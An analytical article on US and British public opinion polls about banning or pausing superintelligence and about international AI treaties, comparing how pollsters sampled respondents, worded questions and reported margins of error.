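# Public opinion polls on banning superintelligence and on international AI treaties

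## How the public is surveyed about advanced AI

Since 2023, polling organisations have asked people, mostly in the United States, whether governments should halt or forbid the development of superintelligent AI, and whether countries should agree on common limits. Majorities, sometimes very large ones, often say yes. How well these results reflect public opinion depends on how the pollsters found respondents and exactly what they asked.

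### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at almost all intellectual tasks. Few respondents already have that definition in mind, so careful pollsters supply one. In the autumn of 2025, the consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI. The survey used the label "superhuman AI". According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read about systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. The text went beyond a definition by adding that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. It also mentioned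 both the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing more advanced AI, usually until developers meet some safety condition. A ban is a legal prohibition, which can be permanent or conditional, meaning that it ends once somebody has shown the technology to be safe. In practice, a conditional ban and a pause can be hard to tell apart. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that began work in 2023 and argues for government limits on advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about a "ban". The proposal, as worded in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing systems, until research had proved such systems safe. Many people would call that a pause with the force of law. It is also much broader than a ban on superintelligence,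 because it would stop the next ordinary model too.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines an AI pause with a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Someone who favours the bill may care about only one of these measures.

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits AI development or sets rules for it. Shared safety standards are a weaker form of cooperation. AIPI's June survey included a question on shared standards, using nuclear technology and aviation safety as comparisons, but respondents could support such standards without supporting binding limits.

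### Who asks

AIPI and FLI both have positions on the issues they commission polls about. This does not make the polls wrong, but it means that an interested party chose the subject, often chose the wording, and decided which result to put in the headline.

Commercial firms poll for whoever hires them. YouGov, one of the largest, runs a regular survey with The Economist, from which it reported in February 2026 that 58% of Americans trust AI little or not at all (YouGov, 2026). It also polls for CBS News (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters conducted for AIPI in July 2023. Readers who know only that a result comes from "a YouGov poll" therefore know something about the panel but very little about who wrote the question.

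Other pollsters have no stake in AI policy: Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, and AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Pew describes itself as a "nonpartisan, nonadvocacy fact tank" in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Independent pollsters also work with partners. Gallup runs a series on AI with Bentley University and has run another study with SCSP, a think tank concerned with technological competition.

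### Panels, weights and the margin of error

One of the two ways pollsters find respondents is by recruiting them at random from the whole population. Pew Research Center recruits its probability panel, the American Trends Panel, by drawing home addresses at random across the country, and for years it gave tablets and data plans to members without internet at home. Quinnipiac keeps no panel for its national polls and instead dials random telephone numbers.

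An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys online. It is cheaper and faster. AIPI, for example, fielded its June survey over web panels in two days. Academics as well as advocates use such samples. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of a nonprobability sample from the firm PureSpectrum, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region.

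Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel, and states that it selected all of them at random. But if the firm that built the panel did not recruit its members at random, selecting randomly from the panel still produces a sample of volunteers.

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If graduates make up half of a sample but only a third of the country, the pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third. AIPI weighted its June sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and by whether respondents passed attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who click without reading. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes weighting a probability panel by age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, 2024 vote and region.

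The two kinds of panel differ far more in recruitment than in weighting. This matters because weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If people who join survey panels also spend more time online and have read more alarming things about AI, adjusting for age or vote may not remove the difference.

The margin of error covers something narrower, namely the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample the formula is

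margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Pollsters usually publish the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. For AIPI's 1,007 voters that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007) = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

AIPI reports a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points for its 1,007 interviews, compared with about ±3.09 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference is almost certainly due to weighting, which counts some answers more than others and so makes the estimates less precise. The design effect, the factor by which the variance grows, is (4.2/3.09)², or about 1.85. The 1,007 interviews are therefore about as informative as a simple random sample of 545.

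A few pollsters publish the design effect, which makes it possible to check their margin of error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for 1,320 adults. The simple formula gives ±2.7 percentage points, and multiplying by √1.67 gives just under ±3.5, which agrees with the published ±3.48. The table shows the same calculation for several surveys, including the June wave of Pew's panel (Pew Research Center, 2026), the spring telephone poll in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the autumn poll in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

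| Survey | Field dates | Sample | Simple margin | Stated margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for FLI | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults, text message and panel | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | none |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults, random-digit telephone | ±2.6 | ±3.3 | 1.6 |
| CBS News, by YouGov | 13–15 May 2026 | 2,064 adults | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | 1.6 |
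| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, web panels | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults, probability panel | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability panel | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | 1.9 |

Unlike the other surveys, FLI's reports a margin of error, ±2.2 points, that isn't corrected for weighting, although Bryson Gillette weighted the sample. With a design effect like Quinnipiac's or AP-NORC's, the margin would be nearer ±3. The difference hardly matters for a result of 64%, but it does matter for a four-point gap between two groups. The formula for the margin of error also holds only for random selection, which opt-in samples don't use.

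### Three ways to put the question

In the simplest format, people say whether they agree or disagree with a statement. AIPI used this format three times in a row in June 2026. One statement was "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 86% agreed while 6% disagreed. Another combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it, and 84% agreed. A voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it has no good option except to agree.

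A well-known weakness of agree-or-disagree questions is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort. A pollster can detect this by giving half the sample the opposite statement. AIPI's three statements all lean the same way, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 86% agreement comes from this tendency. It cannot explain all of it, since people evidently can decline to agree. The 2023 YouGov poll for AIPI and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates both used the same sentence, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of the voters in the YouGov poll agreed, compared with only about 40% of the students. The two groups differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the size of the tendency.

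In a support-or-oppose question, the pollster describes one policy and asks whether the respondent favours it, often after a short case for each side. When AIPI asked about government safety testing of AI models, it told voters that supporters expect to catch serious risks early and that critics fear too much government influence and slower American development. 59% of voters supported the policy and 23% opposed it. On six questions of this type in the June survey, opposition was between 14% and 26%, compared with 6% to 8% for the three statements presented without arguments. The gap is what one would expect if hearing an objection makes it easier to object, but the policies also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate that effect.

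A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated alternatives, so the result can depend on what those alternatives are. Sometimes they make little difference. When AIPI asked whether people supported or opposed a formal safety review for advanced models, 65% supported it, and 68% chose it over "light-touch oversight" with companies testing their own models. The same people answered both questions within minutes, however, and may have wanted to be consistent. The alternative mattered a great deal when AIPI asked people to choose between its conditional ban and no regulation, and then between the ban and mandatory safety measures.

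All of these forms will also collect answers from people who had no opinion until the pollster asked, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 19% of adults said they knew hardly anything about AI, yet all but 4% of that group said how concerned they were about it. People can reasonably worry about something they do not understand, but they have much less to go on when choosing between a conditional ban and mandatory safety measures for systems that nobody has built.

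Weakly held opinions change easily. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event before and after an hour-long talk and Q&A. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Of 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The sample was very small and self-selected, and Soares co-wrote the study. Still, most poll respondents are more like the newcomers than the experts, and an opponent of regulation might well have moved them the other way in a talk of the same length.

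### The general mood

Surveys that don't mention a ban provide a useful baseline. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but that cannot explain the rise, because the share was still only 38% in December 2022, when the new wording was already in use. It reached 52% by August 2023 and has barely changed since.

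The overall share of adults who were concerned stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Other pollsters report quite different numbers for what sounds like the same thing. Quinnipiac found 80% of adults very or somewhat concerned about AI in March 2026. But Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, so people could report both, and 35% said they were at least somewhat excited. Pew makes people weigh one against the other. AIPI did much the same in June 2026, with a scale running from "mostly excited" to "mostly concerned", and 56% of its likely voters chose the concerned side. That is close to Pew's 52% in the same month, which is mildly reassuring about the accuracy of opt-in panels, at least on a broad question like this one.

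A middle option has a similar effect. In the Bentley University survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier and close to the 40% in 2023. Another 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about people's day-to-day lives and named only harm and good as outcomes. In that poll, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

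Distrust of the companies is steadier. In Pew's August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, which McClain and colleagues published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the same share among 5,119 adults in February 2026, although Republicans had become less distrustful and Democrats more so. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Many people also distrust the government, which would have to enforce any ban. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

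Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, commented that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

In late September 2026, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Pew asked a similar question in February, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, and 16% chose the "not sure" option that Pew offered. In a January Fox News poll, summarised in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward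 From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% said too fast, 33% about right and 6% too slow. The "too fast" share is thus much the same whether or not a sizeable group says it is unsure. Some respondents surely have no real opinion, and most of them seem to choose "about right" when they don't say they are unsure.

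## What polls find on pausing or banning superintelligence

In 2023 YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development, depending on the framing, and 19% to 23% opposed it. AIPI reported the same year that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

Support was lower for pausing AI development than for slowing it down. But preventing superintelligence was no less popular than a pause, even though it is a stricter measure with no obvious end date. A likely reason is that a pause could delay products people hope to use next year, while prevention would stop only superintelligence, which few respondents probably felt they needed. The samples and questions also differed, so a gap of a few points means little.

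People expected superintelligence fairly soon. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports forecasts from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, an academic study of US adults. The median forecast was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Superintelligence is by definition well beyond human level, so the identical forecasts suggest that many people did not distinguish sharply between the two. That is a reason to read the early results as opinions about very powerful AI in general.

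### The Future of Life Institute's poll of 2025

In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults, run from 29 September to 5 October 2025, respondents read descriptions of superhuman AI and "expert-level AI". The latter meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing patients or carrying out a business plan over several years. Respondents then said how each should be developed, if at all. The table combines results from Bryson Gillette with those in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

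| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous (the pollster's label) | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The first two rows of the superhuman column make up the 64% that FLI put among its highlights. Both groups oppose developing superhuman AI now, but they may disagree later. Based on their answers, half of adults (34% plus 16%) would accept it if a developer convincingly proved it safe, while the 30% who support a permanent ban would still oppose it.

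The share of people objecting (the first two rows combined) was seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, at 64% versus 57%, while the share answering "never" was 13 points higher. So some people who would accept expert-level AI once it was shown to be safe apparently would not accept superhuman AI on the same terms. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible.

Respondents also rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Two-thirds (67%) thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so many people evidently accepted both. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build it. Some of them presumably did not believe in the risk, and others may have misread the double negative. The share calling a risk a bad reason stayed between 22% and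 24% for all six risks on the list, which included extinction and the concentration of power. This suggests that one group rejected or misread the whole list rather than judging each risk separately.

### Does knowing more about AI make people more cautious?

Bryson Gillette tested respondents with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the 24% who scored high, 72% took one of the two cautious positions on superhuman AI, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. The low-scoring group had only about 300 people, but a 23-point gap is far too wide to be sampling error.

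It is less clear that knowledge produced the caution. Two of the test questions were whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can already act to avoid being shut down. Bryson Gillette counted "yes" as the right answer to both, and most respondents got them wrong. A high score therefore depended partly on believing things about AI that may be true but are also reasons to want it stopped. Age could also be part of the explanation, because 47% of the high scorers were 55 or older and people in the cautious camp were older than average.

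Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. People who wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed were more likely than average to say that they knew nothing about AI or only the basics. Of those content with its development, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 22% worked in technology. Insiders may know something that the test missed, but they may also like AI because their living depends on it, or overrate what they know. Campaigners could use this survey to argue either that informed people want a halt or that they don't, depending on which measure of knowledge they picked.

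### Support for incompatible policies

In separate questions in the same survey, respondents rated several approaches to developing advanced AI, each on its own. An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe got 64% support. The match with the figure for the two cautious positions is a coincidence, since this question covered advanced AI in general. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73%, and about as many people favoured regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release.

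Support for a pause and support for slow development add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both, even though the two exclude each other if taken literally. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation had the most support.

Someone who wants more caution can reasonably approve of every cautious proposal on a list. The ratings measure how many people find a policy acceptable, but they don't show which policy those people would choose.

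### What happens when the alternative changes

AIPI's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters made people choose between three approaches to regulation, presented two at a time.

Under "no regulation", users would be solely responsible for illegal activity and AI model makers would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", the law would require companies to build safety measures and security standards into their most advanced models. The "ban" was the temporary one described earlier, on any AI system more powerful than existing ones.

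AIPI found that respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

Support for the ban fell from 63% in the first contest to 21% in the second, so at least two-thirds of those who picked the ban over no regulation abandoned it once they could have guardrails. The drop was steep in both parties, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters are rejecting the unregulated option. That seems right, and it makes the 63% poor evidence that voters want a ban as such.

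However, the result could well have been closer if AIPI had described guardrails that might fail. It told voters that the guardrails would deal with extreme risks, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone make a bioweapon. Supporters of a ban dispute that any guardrail can do this, and many of them want to stop development because they believe nobody yet knows how to keep a much more capable system under control. A voter who accepted AIPI's description was choosing between two routes to safety, only one of which also allowed progress, and so had little reason to choose the ban.

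The ban is also broad, so a voter who fears superintelligence but wants better medical software has good reason to reject it. For both reasons, the 21% figure probably understates how many people would choose a ban on superintelligence alone.

In the same survey, AIPI also asked whether companies should refrain from building systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them, and 82% agreed while 8% disagreed. Taken literally, that is a conditional halt to superintelligence. At least 48% of voters must have agreed with it and still chosen guardrails over the ban.

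The two answers are less contradictory than they seem. The statement covers only smarter-than-human systems and includes nothing about making them illegal. A voter could also think that a company would demonstrate control through mandatory guardrails against AI evading human control. AIPI presented the statement, like its other two of this type, without an opposing argument.

In a September survey of AP-NORC's probability panel, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, Ortutay and Sanders report. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, so respondents were not simply calling everything important.

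### The data-centre questions

AIPI also asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. This is the simplest case, because respondents don't have to imagine an unfamiliar technology and the ban is always worded the same way, as no new data centres in their community.

When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centres. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on the AI systems, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centres. Democrats split evenly on the second choice, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred data centres with guardrails by 54% to 29%.

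The guardrails in this question could cover job protections, such as retraining for workers, as well as safety, so some of the 19 points may have come from people worried about employment.

Support for the data-centre ban nevertheless fell by only a third, compared with two-thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. One plausible explanation is that people object to data centres for reasons that rules about AI models don't address, such as noise or electricity demand. Opposition to more powerful AI may be easier to satisfy with a promise of safety, because it is mostly about safety.

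### The polls of September 2026

Three polls that came out in September 2026 appear to disagree about whether Americans want to stop AI.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

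CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

In a poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Of those polled, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer.

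A change in mood during the month probably doesn't explain the difference. Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news, but the share of people telling Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in daily life had barely changed since March. The difference more likely comes from the questions. Data for Progress asked people to accept or reject a single bill, so people who preferred a slowdown couldn't say so, and supporting the bill was their closest option. Quinnipiac included a slowdown among its answers, and it was the most popular choice.

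The bill's definition of superintelligence probably also increased support. According to Common Dreams, the bill prohibits programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down. The second condition describes a machine out of control, which hardly anybody wants. Whether the ban would cover a very capable but obedient system is a hard legal question, and a respondent could support the bill without noticing it.

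The polls also differ on when a halt would end. Quinnipiac's would end when safety "can be evaluated", which, read literally, requires only a working test. AIPI's ban would last until research had proved more powerful systems safe, which a strict reader might think impossible. In the plan announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the pause would end once a federal regulator had established safety rules. Respondents had to guess how long a halt of this kind would last, which could be anywhere from six months to forever.

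The table sets out what each question would prohibit, for how long, and what else respondents could choose.

| Poll | What it would prohibit | For how long | Alternative offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for FLI, 2025: position | Superhuman AI | For ever (30%), or until shown safe and controllable (34%) | Development through normal business or as quickly as possible | 64% for one of the two |
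| Future of Life Institute, same survey: approaches | Development of advanced AI | Until proven safe | None; rated on its own | 64% support |
| AIPI, June 2026: statement | Systems smarter than humans | Until companies can demonstrate control | None; agree or disagree | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AIPI, June 2026: ban | Anything more powerful than existing systems | Until research proves safety | No regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
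| AIPI, June 2026: ban | Anything more powerful than existing systems | Until research proves safety | Mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, via Common Dreams | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development | For ever, and until a regulator sets rules | None; support or oppose | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Development of "powerful AI systems" | Until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, and two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

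Every result above 60% comes from a question that offered no moderate option, except for FLI's position question, where the figure combines two answers. When Quinnipiac and AIPI offered a slowdown or mandatory guardrails as alternatives, between a fifth and a third of respondents still chose to stop development.

None of these questions compares a ban on superintelligence alone with mandatory guardrails for all other AI, although many campaigners propose that narrower ban. FLI's finding that 30% answered "never" is probably the best available guide to how many Americans want a permanent ban, but it comes from a single poll taken before the warnings and resignations of 2026.

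## What polls find on treaties and on competition with China

A national ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Campaigners therefore also want international agreements, and polls suggest Americans like the idea. But pollsters have asked about four different things: shared safety standards, an international body to oversee AI, a treaty on one use such as weapons, and a treaty that stops superintelligence.

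A treaty to stop superintelligence would require far more than the other treaties. In a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some models already exceeded in 2025. Members would track AI chips, give inspectors physical access to them, restrict some research and, if necessary, disrupt other countries' superintelligence projects. The United States would also give up its technological lead.

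### Shared safety standards

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 55% of respondents supported the United States working with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, 26% opposed it and 19% were not sure. Support was lowest among Republicans, with 49% supporting and 33% opposing, compared with 55% and 28% among Democrats and 60% and 16% among independents.

Before answering, voters read a case for each side. They were told that supporters think dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control cross borders, and that coordinating with allies would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They were also told that opponents fear agreements could constrain American developers and give foreign governments influence over them, while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions".

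AIPI's one-sided statements about keeping AI under control drew over 80% agreement, nearly 30 points more than the question on shared international standards. Unlike that question, the statements described goals without mentioning the possible downsides of reaching them, so the gap doesn't show how much support falls when control becomes international.

The domestic policies that AIPI presented with arguments on both sides make a better comparison. Support for them ranged from 59% for government safety testing to 71% for a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Support for shared standards was 4 to 16 points lower, and opposition was higher than for any of the domestic policies. The international element probably puts some people off, but part of the gap may come from other differences between the policies.

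The opponents' case also assumed that China would stay outside the agreement. Some of the 26% might accept standards that China had to follow too, and some of the 55% may have been thinking only of allies.

### An international body, and who should decide

Support is higher for an international agency. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports that 77% of 3,610 registered voters surveyed in February 2024 favoured an agency for large-scale AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. The agency would set standards and could monitor and inspect developers to check that they met them.

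This seems to be the closest an American poll has come to asking about the inspections in a superintelligence treaty. But the inspectors in this question would check that large AI projects were following the rules, not that nobody was running such a project.

The Maryland researchers give respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, after experts on both sides have reviewed the material. One-sided wording is therefore unlikely to explain the 77%. But people who have just read a balanced briefing know more than the voters a campaign would have to persuade.

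Poll results on who should be in charge of AI depend heavily on the answers offered. In the autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, international scientific organisations came first when people were asked who should decide on advanced AI, with national government agencies a very close second. AI companies came fourth overall, but Bryson Gillette found that they came first among people who scored low on its test of AI knowledge.

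In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. These answers account for nearly all respondents, so Fox evidently did not offer an international body as an option.

In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND asked its panel of 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above", according to Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Among those who did choose an option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

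Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans are open to international governance. This is generous, because a public-private partnership can be entirely American. They also treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, although it could equally mean distrusting everyone on the list. Their analysis of who chose what is more informative. The more people cared about monitoring AI, the more likely they were to choose a multinational partnership. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not clearly more or less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

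### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can use AI to fire on targets without human control. In a survey of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

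Respondents again read arguments on both sides. One argument against the treaty was that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand, and at least 60% found it convincing. At least a third of adults must therefore have found it convincing and still supported the treaty.

Support had been 81% in the 2024 survey. Most of the fall was among Democrats, whose support dropped from 85% to 77%. But the earlier survey covered registered voters from a different panel, so the actual change in opinion may be smaller.

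The weapons result is poor evidence of what voters think about a superintelligence treaty, because a limit on training AI could affect products they use every day, whereas few of them expect to use an autonomous weapon.

### A treaty against smarter-than-human AI

The poll question closest to a superintelligence treaty comes from a British survey that YouGov conducted on 18 and 19 October 2023 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 78% supported a global watchdog to regulate AI. The 18-point difference is a good reason not to treat support for an international body as support for a ban.

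The treaty was more popular with people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than with those who had voted to remain (60%), so opposing EU membership evidently didn't stop people from supporting a treaty on AI.

In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, this time about national law. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 60% again wanted to outlaw the development of smarter-than-human models. Support rose to 75% for prohibiting systems that can escape their environments. As with the definition in the Sanders–Casar bill, a ban becomes more popular when the question describes a machine out of control. *2025 Poll Results* (ControlAI, 2025) reports that 76% supported monitoring large computing clusters, which any treaty limiting AI training would probably require.

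ControlAI has an obvious interest in these results, but the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that usually argues for light regulation of technology, also found little enthusiasm for creating superintelligence. In its British poll that year, only 21% thought that trying to create one was a good idea, and 40% had not known that leading AI companies were trying.

The table groups the main results by the kind of agreement.

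| Kind of agreement | Poll | Respondents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | 55% |
| Agency that sets standards and inspects | Program for Public Consultation, February 2024 | 3,610 US registered voters | 77% |
| Global watchdog | ControlAI, by YouGov, October 2023 | British public | 78% |
| Ban on autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 US adults | 74% |
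| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | ControlAI, by YouGov, October 2023 | British public | 60% |

Pollsters don't seem to have asked Americans what they think of a superintelligence treaty with inspections, whether they would support one only if China joined, or whether they would accept sabotage of a rival's project.

### Care, speed and the race with China

When pollsters make people choose between careful and rapid AI development, far more choose careful development. Balara reports that in the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The second option reflects a common argument against limits on AI, that they would let China overtake the United States.

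AIPI had found much the same in late June 2024, when 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a "careful controlled approach" over moving quickly to build the most powerful systems. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* gives the sample as 1,040. The careful approach included preventing the release of tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit, so a voter could have chosen it out of fear of China.

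Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey in which 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world leader in developing AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a much higher figure, 72%, but this is the share who rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called it "somewhat important", so 77% gave it at least some importance. The two surveys' figures differ mostly because they use different cutoffs for importance.

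In AP-NORC's September 2026 survey, slightly under half of adults called it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Competition ranked well below human control.

American voters widely support keeping AI away from rival countries. In June 2026, 64% of likely voters polled by AIPI supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them, after reading that such restrictions could hurt American companies. When asked to choose a priority, 71% picked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% picked giving developers the freedom to innovate. The first option combined two aims, neither of which requires American companies to develop AI faster.

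People can consistently want their country to develop AI carefully and to stay ahead of a rival, because a lead depends on both countries' speeds. A country can stay ahead by moving faster, but also by denying its rival chips and guarding its own secrets. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 64% wanted it stopped or delayed until shown to be safe, so at least 23% must have held both views.

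The conflict appears when a pollster says that caution could mean losing the lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. This poll is probably a better guide than the Fox result to how a unilateral pause would fare in a hard political fight, because its opponents would keep bringing up China.

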